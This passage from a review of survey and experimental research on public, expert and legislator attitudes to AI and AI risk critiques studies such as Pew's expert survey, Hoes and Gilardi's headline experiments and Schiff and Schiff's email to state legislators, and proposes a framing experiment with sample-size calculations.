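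Another explanation is trust in institutions. Biały and colleagues report that confidence in institutions can stand in for confidence in AI, because few people can judge the technology directly. People in Singapore, Indonesia and India have high trust in their own country's regulation and are optimistic about AI, while people in the United States have low trust and are concerned. But the comparison rests on a small number of countries that also differ in many other ways, including wealth, religion and politics. The explanation would be more convincing if, within each country, people who trusted the government were more hopeful about AI than people of the same age and income who did not.

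The more cautionary tone of North American news may matter as well, though editors there may simply be following their readers.

The weakest explanations appeal to a lasting Asian attitude to machines. Japan and Indonesia are both in Asia but are near opposite ends of the AI Monitor. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI, and culture changes too slowly to explain such a rise in one year.

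### Experts and the public

In 2024 Pew Research Center surveyed American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, and published the comparison in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The figures for a positive effect on how people do their jobs were 73% and 23%. Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, and summarised the public's fears as the erosion of human abilities and a sense that nobody can control AI.

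Despite their optimism, more than half of the experts worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, as did more than half of the public. A company that cites the experts' optimism as an argument against new rules is leaving out this finding.

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the public and Anthropic staff in August 2026 when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for those tasks. 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

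The public's 39% is less certain than it looks. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 박정환's Korean summary of the study, explains that the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in panel and could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them. If the Nobel question was typical, 39% of those with an opinion was between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. The staff had no "don't know" option but could skip a question. When the pollster repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure was 44%. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap of about 50 points.

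Anthropic's employees may be right that AI will advance faster than the public expects. They work with it every day, and among those who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of the public said it had cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in its success. Their work also differs from most people's. A comparison with programmers elsewhere would show how much of the gap comes from working at Anthropic and how much from having a job that AI does well.

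In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, rather than about how labour markets work.

The study's most quotable figures are for economic growth in 2030, with a median of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. The researchers calculated them by running each person's answers about AI through Anthropic's own economic model. Nobody in either group made these forecasts themselves, so it would be wrong to report that the staff "expect 17% growth".

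Other experts give much later dates for a more demanding milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AI reaches the milestone this century. These dates do not contradict the Anthropic staff, since AI could make a great scientific discovery long before it surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and translators.

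### Similar forecasts, different policies

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults whether AI would ever be able to feel and perceive. The two groups' forecasts were close. In May 2024, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that such a system already existed, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

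Those forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents gave probabilities for set dates, while others were asked for the date when the chance would reach a set level. Among the public, those asked for dates gave a median of 2075 for a 90% chance, but those asked for probabilities put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Respondents who had to give dates could not answer "never", which probably explains some of the difference. Polls that ask when AGI will arrive can have the same problem.

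The two groups disagreed more about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Sixty-six percent of the public supported immediate government regulation, compared with 41% of researchers. The groups' forecasts were similar, so they can't explain these gaps. The public was more likely to think that such systems would be especially dangerous to humanity (59% to 46%), and researchers may also dislike restrictions on their own field.

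Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any task on the list. So when pollsters asking about AGI describe AI that matches skilled professionals, many respondents may imagine a conscious machine, while an AI researcher imagines a very capable program.

### Who counts as an expert

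| Survey | Who counted as an expert or insider | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, living in the United States | 1,013 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Researchers who had published at leading AI venues | 582 |
| Sacher and colleagues | Anthropic employees from every department | 1,334 |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | People with graduate courses or a year's professional experience in machine learning | 111 |

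These groups have different knowledge. An author at an AI conference may know a great deal about image recognition and little about arguments for existential risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may resist them. Those least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to seek the arguments out.

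The mix of experts in a survey can decide its result. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents gave an average rating of 3.13, just on the side of agreement, to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 but made up only 9% of the sample, which implies an average of about 3.3 for everyone else. If half the sample had worked on safety, the overall average would have been about 2.4, and the press could have reported that experts take catastrophic risk seriously. The published averages for safety researchers suggest that only seven of them rated the statements.

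Severin Field, who ran the survey, emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The figure for everyone emailed could be anywhere from 8%, if all the non-respondents disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey on it.

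Ordinary polls have low response rates too, but pollsters can partly correct for them by weighting the sample to match a census. There is no census of AI experts, and to take one, researchers would first have to agree on who counts as an expert.

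## Testing whether framing changes what people think

People who know the arguments about existential risk tend to worry more than people who don't, but a survey can't show whether the arguments caused the worry, whereas an experiment can. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophic AI made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. None of the experiments described here compared the test frame or the mirror frame with a plain statement of the same facts.

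### Why random assignment matters

Suppose regular readers of AI news rate their worry about AI at 7 out of 10, and everyone else rates it at 5. The gap of two points has two parts:

gap = effect of reading + difference that would exist anyway

People who are already worried about AI may seek out news about it, which could account for most of the gap in worry between readers and non-readers. Researchers can adjust for differences in age, education or politics, but only if they have measured them. If a coin toss decides who reads the news, worried people are equally likely to land in either group. The groups then start with the same level of worry on average, so the gap between them reflects the effect of reading plus some chance variation, which shrinks as the groups grow.

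Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, studied how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with the public's views of AI development. Their study is closer to the subject of AGI than most media research, but an association can't establish that the exposure caused the views. Someone who already expects AGI soon may choose to watch more films about it. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (2026) reports that heavier users of social media or liberal mass media had more positive opinions of AI, but this is also an association and has the same limit.

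### How a framing experiment is built

The FrameWorks Institute advises researchers and advocates on how to present social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 US adults from opt-in panels, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and then answered questions. A control group went straight to the questions. Some messages included the claim that AI "can amplify bias in society", which is close to the mirror frame's claim about copying.

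The treatment text should differ from the comparison text in only one respect. In the first experiment, one group read a definition of AI and another read the definition plus the message about amplifying bias. But that message also explained how biased data lead to biased results, so a difference between the groups could come from the explanation instead of the metaphor. If the control group reads nothing, the experiment measures the effect of the whole message, including its facts. To measure the effect of the frame alone, researchers need a control group that reads the same facts without the frame.

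Outcome questions should not simply repeat the text. The FrameWorks Institute asked people who had just read that biased data produce biased outcomes whether they agreed that "algorithms can't be biased". Disagreeing may show only that they remembered the message. The institute also asked questions that are harder to answer from the text, about particular policies and about whether people would prefer a candidate who had supported ethical assessments of AI.

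Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. Otherwise they could test dozens of outcomes and report only the ones that worked. Results usually count as statistically significant when the P value, the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, is below 0.05. About one test in 20 therefore gives a false positive when there is no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, preregistered 69 hypotheses. Had all of the effects been zero, three or four would still have looked significant (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). Preregistration alone doesn't prevent this, so they also adjusted their P values for the number of tests.

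A good experiment also includes a follow-up, in which researchers question the same people again days or weeks later. Neither the FrameWorks Institute nor Hoes and Gilardi describe one.

### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such narratives "fearmongering". The hypothesis could be about ordinary people's concerns, or about what governments, funders and newspapers do. Hoes and Gilardi tested the first version.

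Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines and their opening lines on a single topic, which was AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants were volunteers from Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

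In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They realised that this question mixed probability with severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Study 3 included all three measures. The table gives the changes they report for people who saw the catastrophic headlines.

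| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
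| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step. The effect was clear in two studies that used that scale, and weaker on the ten-point scale. The effect was on what people think AI is capable of. Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no effect size for how likely people think a catastrophe is, so it is not proof that headlines make people expect extinction.

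Second, concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Three of the four measures in the table concern AI's immediate harms, and on two of them every estimate went up. On the third, concern fell by 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed significance after adjustment, but the drop did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so that study alone is compatible with only a very small decline. Averaging the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of about 0.2 either way, so a slight distraction effect on this one measure remains possible.

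People in every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

Readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the data allow. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, presents the result as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

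There are two reasons for her caution. First, the rating questions let people be very concerned about everything, so concern about extinction could rise without concern about anything else falling, even though people's attention is limited. A fairer test would make people divide 100 points, or a budget, between present and future risks. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, but their published analysis relies on the ratings. Second, the experiment added headlines about extinction without removing any others, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it.

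The experiments also cannot show what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is sceptical of institutional distraction too, including the common argument that talk of existential risk causes hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show which explanation is right, though one on legislators comes closer.

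### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the event. The survey asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, assuming that companies proceeded "largely unimpeded".

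The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so this was a shift of only one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about them, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

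Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely under the hypothesis that upward moves were more common than downward ones than under the hypothesis that the two were equally common. That rules out chance as an explanation for the shift, but it doesn't identify the cause. The event probably did change the answers, since little else is likely to have changed people's minds in about an hour. But there was no control group of people who attended a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to agree with a speaker who is still in the room. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces that pressure without removing it.

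The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. The results cover only half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and people who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. For these reasons, the figures can't be used to predict how the public would respond.

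### Extinction or jobs?

Some campaigners think warnings like Soares's are a mistake. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about concrete harms mobilise people better than warnings about extinction. They suggest that people notice a message as bold as the title of Soares's book but then dismiss it.

They first argue from psychology that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that people engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after prominent public warnings, while searches about AI and suicide jumped after news reports of teenagers' deaths. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

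An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages directly, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked those that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

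This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't rate every message highly, but it doesn't measure whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs persuaded ten people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction persuaded six. The extinction message would rank last even though it had worked fairly well. The rankings would look the same if neither message persuaded anyone. People may also be poor judges of what would move them to act.

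Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single message could shift its average considerably. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without that line, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of messages on extinction might also have done better. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

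Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological mechanisms apply to AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strongest version of Trippenbach and colleagues' theory. If most people rejected the message to defend themselves against thoughts of extinction, headlines about extinction should not have made them more likely to believe that AI could cause it. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected opinion, as they accept it did. They reply that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, which may be right, but they chose this explanation after the result was known.

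Both sides may be correct, because people can believe a warning and not act on it. Most Americans already tell pollsters they are concerned about human survival, but few treat AI as a leading political issue. An extinction message could increase that concern without getting more people to act. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give each person one message at random and count who signs a real petition. Hoes and Gilardi recorded petition signatures in their first two studies, but their article doesn't discuss the results.

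Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs or chatbots will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that also guard against catastrophe, so they do not ask campaigners to give up on catastrophic risk. They concede that such a campaign could get no further than age restrictions. The FrameWorks Institute also advises communicators to move away from stories of "inevitable harms" and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. That advice is hard to reconcile with the test frame, which presents AGI as a trial that nobody can avoid.

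### Testing wording alone

Most experiments on AI compare messages with different content. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* used a nationally representative online survey to compare a sentence framing AI as "social progress" with one framing it as a "Pandora's box" that could bring about the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was slightly higher among people who saw the hopeful sentence (59%) than among those who saw the frightening one (55%). Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

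Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to changing only the words. They produced two versions of published articles about language models and recommendation systems. Where one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages.

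The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including responsibility for harm, loss of human control and AI's impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers.

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's impact on society became clearly more negative. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

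That comparison is limited because the researchers compared the fifth group only with its own earlier answers. The group also became less confident in safety testing, but the questions on that subject differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop. The evidence on loss of human control, which is the point of many such articles, was inconclusive.

The main experiment also has a small problem. The researchers gave people a reading test after they had seen the text and excluded those who failed. Among those who read about language models, this removed 25 of 200 people from the group with human-like wording and 38 of 200 from the other. If the excluded people differed in their views, the two groups were no longer quite comparable. Testing attention before people see the text avoids this.

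Metaphors can matter more when people are about to use a system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), participants planned a trip with a person they believed was a chatbot. The description they read beforehand, such as "shrewd travel executive", affected how they evaluated the chatbot. But a travel assistant that someone has just used is very different from an AGI that nobody has used. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses people's own metaphors for AI, which can show what people think but not how hearing a metaphor affects them.

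The test frame adds a moral judgement but no facts about AI. This is more than a change of wording, so the results for human-like wording may not apply to it.

### An experiment on the test and mirror frames

An experiment on the two frames could begin with a paragraph that every group reads except a control group with no text:

"Companies are trying to build AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They train it on records of what people have written and done. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that it would follow human instructions. If it did, it could help cure many diseases. If it didn't, it could kill everyone."

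Only the ending would vary.

| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Plain risk | "This is a serious danger, and experts are watching it closely. The outcome depends on finding a solution in time." |
| Test | "This is humanity's test, and there is no way to avoid it. The outcome depends on whether we are wise enough." |
| Mirror | "This is humanity's mirror, and it will show us what we value. The outcome depends on what we choose to build." |

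The test version and the shared paragraph together meet all four conditions on the checklist for the test frame. The mirror version contains the values claim, so a team studying the copying or upbringing claim would have to write another version. Each frame should have several versions so that one clumsy sentence can't decide the result, as the line about the therapist nearly did for mental health.

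The outcome questions should follow from what critics say the frames do. Participants could divide 100 points of responsibility among companies, governments and ordinary people. If O'Sullivan is right that talk of "humanity" hides who makes the decisions, readers of the test version should give companies fewer points than readers of the plain version. Participants could also choose between safety standards and a ban, rank AI against other political issues, and say whether they think anyone can still stop superintelligence. To test the effect of terminology, the researchers could call the system "AGI" for half of each group and "superintelligence" for the other half, without changing its description.

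Because the versions share the same facts, any difference in how readers respond to them is likely to be small. Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If one group is more worried on average by 0.1 standard deviations, a person picked at random from that group would be more worried than a person picked at random from the other about 53 times in 100.

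The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. With *d* = 0.1 this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570. The three versions and the control group would need about 6,280 people altogether. Halving the difference would quadruple the sample.

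The same formula gives the smallest difference that earlier experiments could reliably detect, assuming that they divided people equally and simply compared averages.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Up to 1,200 | 0.11 at best |
| Hou and colleagues, technologies combined | About 360 | 0.21 |
| FrameWorks Institute, second experiment | About 225 | 0.26 |

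None of them was large enough to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. A finding of "no effect" from groups of 225 people means only that there was probably no large effect.

### Fading and competing messages

Hou and colleagues measured responses within a single session, as did Kestin and Soares, so it is unclear how long the changes lasted. The effects may have faded within days. To find out, researchers would need to question people again after, say, two weeks. If 30% failed to return, each group would have to start with about 2,240 people to end with 1,570.

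Fading would not make framing unimportant, because people meet the same ideas repeatedly. Imagine that one article raises worry by 0.1 standard deviations and that the effect halves every week. After a month, less than a tenth of it is left. But someone who reads such an article every week carries what remains of all the earlier ones, and the total approaches

0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2

Steady coverage would then keep worry at twice the level that one article produces, and the worry would fade soon after the coverage stopped. But the halving time is made up, and people may also tire of a repeated message. Only an experiment with repeated exposure could show whether they do.

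Outside an experiment, people also encounter competing messages. Each group in Hoes and Gilardi's studies saw headlines of one kind, but a newspaper reader may see a warning about extinction beside an advertisement for an AI assistant. If the two are equally persuasive, their effects could cancel out. Competing messages could also make people think harder or encourage them to keep their original view.

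In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave each of 176 students one of four versions of an article about software that recognises emotions. The versions described its benefits, its dangers, both, or neither. Describing both produced more hope and enthusiasm than their separate effects would suggest, and nothing else changed. Obozintsev concluded that addressing people's fears alongside the benefits may be an effective way to promote positive feelings about AI.

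The evidence for that is thin. With about 44 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.6 standard deviations or more. She also examined about a dozen outcomes. If there were no real effects and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) used a larger sample of 1,035 Americans and included a group that saw competing interpretations, but their subject was AI image generators.

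Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing and concluded that it is powerful but that "its effects are not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue. Researchers could check this for the test frame by showing some participants O'Sullivan's objection straight after the test version. If their answers matched those of people who read the plain version, that one objection would have been enough to undo the frame.

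## Testing whether stories about AI get legislators' attention

Experiments on the public are weak evidence about legislators, who can ask staff, party leaders and lobbyists what matters. In the most relevant experiment on legislators, stories about AI made them more likely to click on a link or sign up for a webinar, by about as much as expert information did. But the stories covered subjects such as competition with China and a wrongful arrest, rather than the fate of humanity.

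### An email to every state legislator

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report a preregistered experiment that they ran in late 2021 with an AI think tank. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, offering information about AI and a webinar that December. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails combined two subjects, technological competition and ethics, with three kinds of content:

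- The narrative version told a story about AI.
- The expert version gave neutral information, with a fact sheet.
- The control version described the think tank and linked to its website.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, a summary by Schiff and Schiff (2024) for the London School of Economics, gives two examples of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China. The other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

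Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 34% higher with a narrative than with the control email (their summary gives 30%), and 28% higher with expert information. Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

Both percentages are relative increases, and neither the abstract nor the summary gives the share of control offices that engaged, so the absolute effect could be tiny or substantial. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the rate to 2.7%, or seven more offices in every thousand. If 20% had engaged, the same increase would bring it to 26.8%, or 68 more in every thousand. The 34% is hard to interpret without the real starting rate, which may be in the full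 article. Later work by the same researchers reports a rate of about 2%, but that was the response to a follow-up survey.

The experiment does not show that stories work better than facts. Even with the invented rate of 20%, the narrative and expert groups would have differed by only 1.2 percentage points, a gap that chance would often produce with about 2,400 offices in each group.

Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states with little experience of AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff could not randomly assign these characteristics, so other differences between states may explain the results.

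### Why the result does not carry over to the test frame

The story about China presents AI as a race between countries. The story about Williams describes a police error and its victim, and a state legislator could respond with a bill on facial recognition. A paragraph calling AGI a test of humanity has no victim and suggests no obvious bill. It might attract more clicks than either story, or fewer, but the experiment didn't include an email with that framing.

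The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI may have been a novelty to state legislators.

Clicks also don't measure agreement. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) tested messages to state legislators about public investment in childcare and found that narratives could reduce legislators' support. A campaign that measured only clicks might therefore count a story that lost votes as a success.

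### Does Congress follow the public?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied attention on a larger scale, but without an experiment. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used lists of keywords to identify three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the competition frame as a contest with China, and the ethics frame as a source of problems such as bias and threats to safety or human rights. One text could contain all three.

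Over the three years, the ethics frame grew from almost none of Congress members' AI tweets to about half, and the competition frame from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics frame grew only from 5 or 6% to 8%. These shares aren't directly comparable with the newspaper's, because an article has far more words than a tweet and so is more likely to contain a keyword. Innovation keywords, for example, appeared in 90% of the articles and 19% of the public's tweets.

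To test for influence, Schiff first used a regression that allows for each group's own momentum from week to week. In its simplest form it is

change in Congress's tweets = *β* × change in the public's tweets + error

where *β* measures how closely the two move together. The table gives the results for weeks in which the public's tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

| Subject of the tweets | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets by Congress | Increase | P value |
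|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress's attention to AI in general but, of the three frames, only its attention to innovation. The second conclusion is too strong. The 95% interval for ethics, calculated from the P value, runs from about −5% to +31%, which easily includes the 20.2% for innovation. The data are too sparse to show that Congress responds more to the public's economic interests than to its ethical concerns. Schiff allows that the public may have some influence on Congress's attention to ethics.

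This regression also compares tweets from the same week, so it cannot show who went first. Schiff ran it in the other direction and found that Congress's tweeting was associated with an increase of only 2.4% in the public's. He takes the contrast as a sign that influence runs mostly from the public to Congress. But Congress's count averages seven tweets a week and the public's averages 31,000, and the smaller count naturally varies more in percentage terms. A single correlation would therefore produce a large percentage in one direction and a small one in the other. The P values, 0.003 and 0.002, are nearly the same, as expected if both regressions picked up the same correlation.

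His second method, vector autoregression, is better evidence because it uses the order of events. It predicts each group's output from what all three groups published in the previous two weeks. The public's tweets still helped predict Congress's tweets, accounting for 9 to 10% of the variation, but Congress's tweets did not help predict the public's. The pattern across the three frames was about the same as before.

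Even if the public tweets about AI before legislators do, this does not show that the public influenced them, because enthusiasts may react to a new AI system sooner than a congressional office can approve a statement on it. Schiff warns that such outside events make it unsafe to infer causation. His sample of the public is also unusual, since most people never post about AI with a hashtag.

*Bottom Up?* applied similar methods to more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, on all kinds of issues. It found that state legislators respond both to debates in Congress and to the public in their own states. That makes it more plausible that the public has some influence on legislators' attention to AI, but neither study measured talk of AGI or extinction as a separate frame.

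In an earlier paper, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that broad statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. The government did better with problems that seemed to have a technical solution, such as privacy, than with inequality. Talk of humanity's wisdom would presumably be even harder to turn into a proposal.

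### How AI became partisan in the states

How a bill is framed can also determine who opposes it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) compared four cases of AI regulation that state legislatures enacted between 2019 and 2022, with two Illinois laws treated as one case.

| State and year | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
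| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers get consent before using AI to review interview videos | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some of those employers report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

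In Idaho, supporters of the bill first argued that the software could introduce racial bias, and opponents denied there was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that people should at least be able to see how the software worked. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. The new argument was not the only reason it passed, because a trade association of bail insurers had helped draft the bill. Bail insurers lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, which the software makes easier.

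Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators from both parties can agree on AI when it seems to pose a new or unknown problem, but divide when a bill connects AI to an existing dispute, such as racial justice, or imposes stronger regulation. If so, the test frame might avoid a party fight, because neither party is associated with the subject of humanity's maturity. However, none of the bills was about AGI, and in Idaho legislators accepted a weaker law to reach agreement. The researchers suggest that such agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus" that ends when someone proposes stricter rules.

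Four cases cannot isolate the effect of a frame. The two Colorado bills differed in industry, witnesses and remedy as well as in the arguments for them. Jacobson and colleagues also left out bills that failed, and partisanship may have done the most damage there.

In their survey of state legislators, from late 2021 and early 2022, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Asked how to govern AI, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators responded, about 43 of them Democrats. With so few responses, the margin of error for a gap between the parties is about 18 points, so the survey could have missed a sizeable disagreement about risks.

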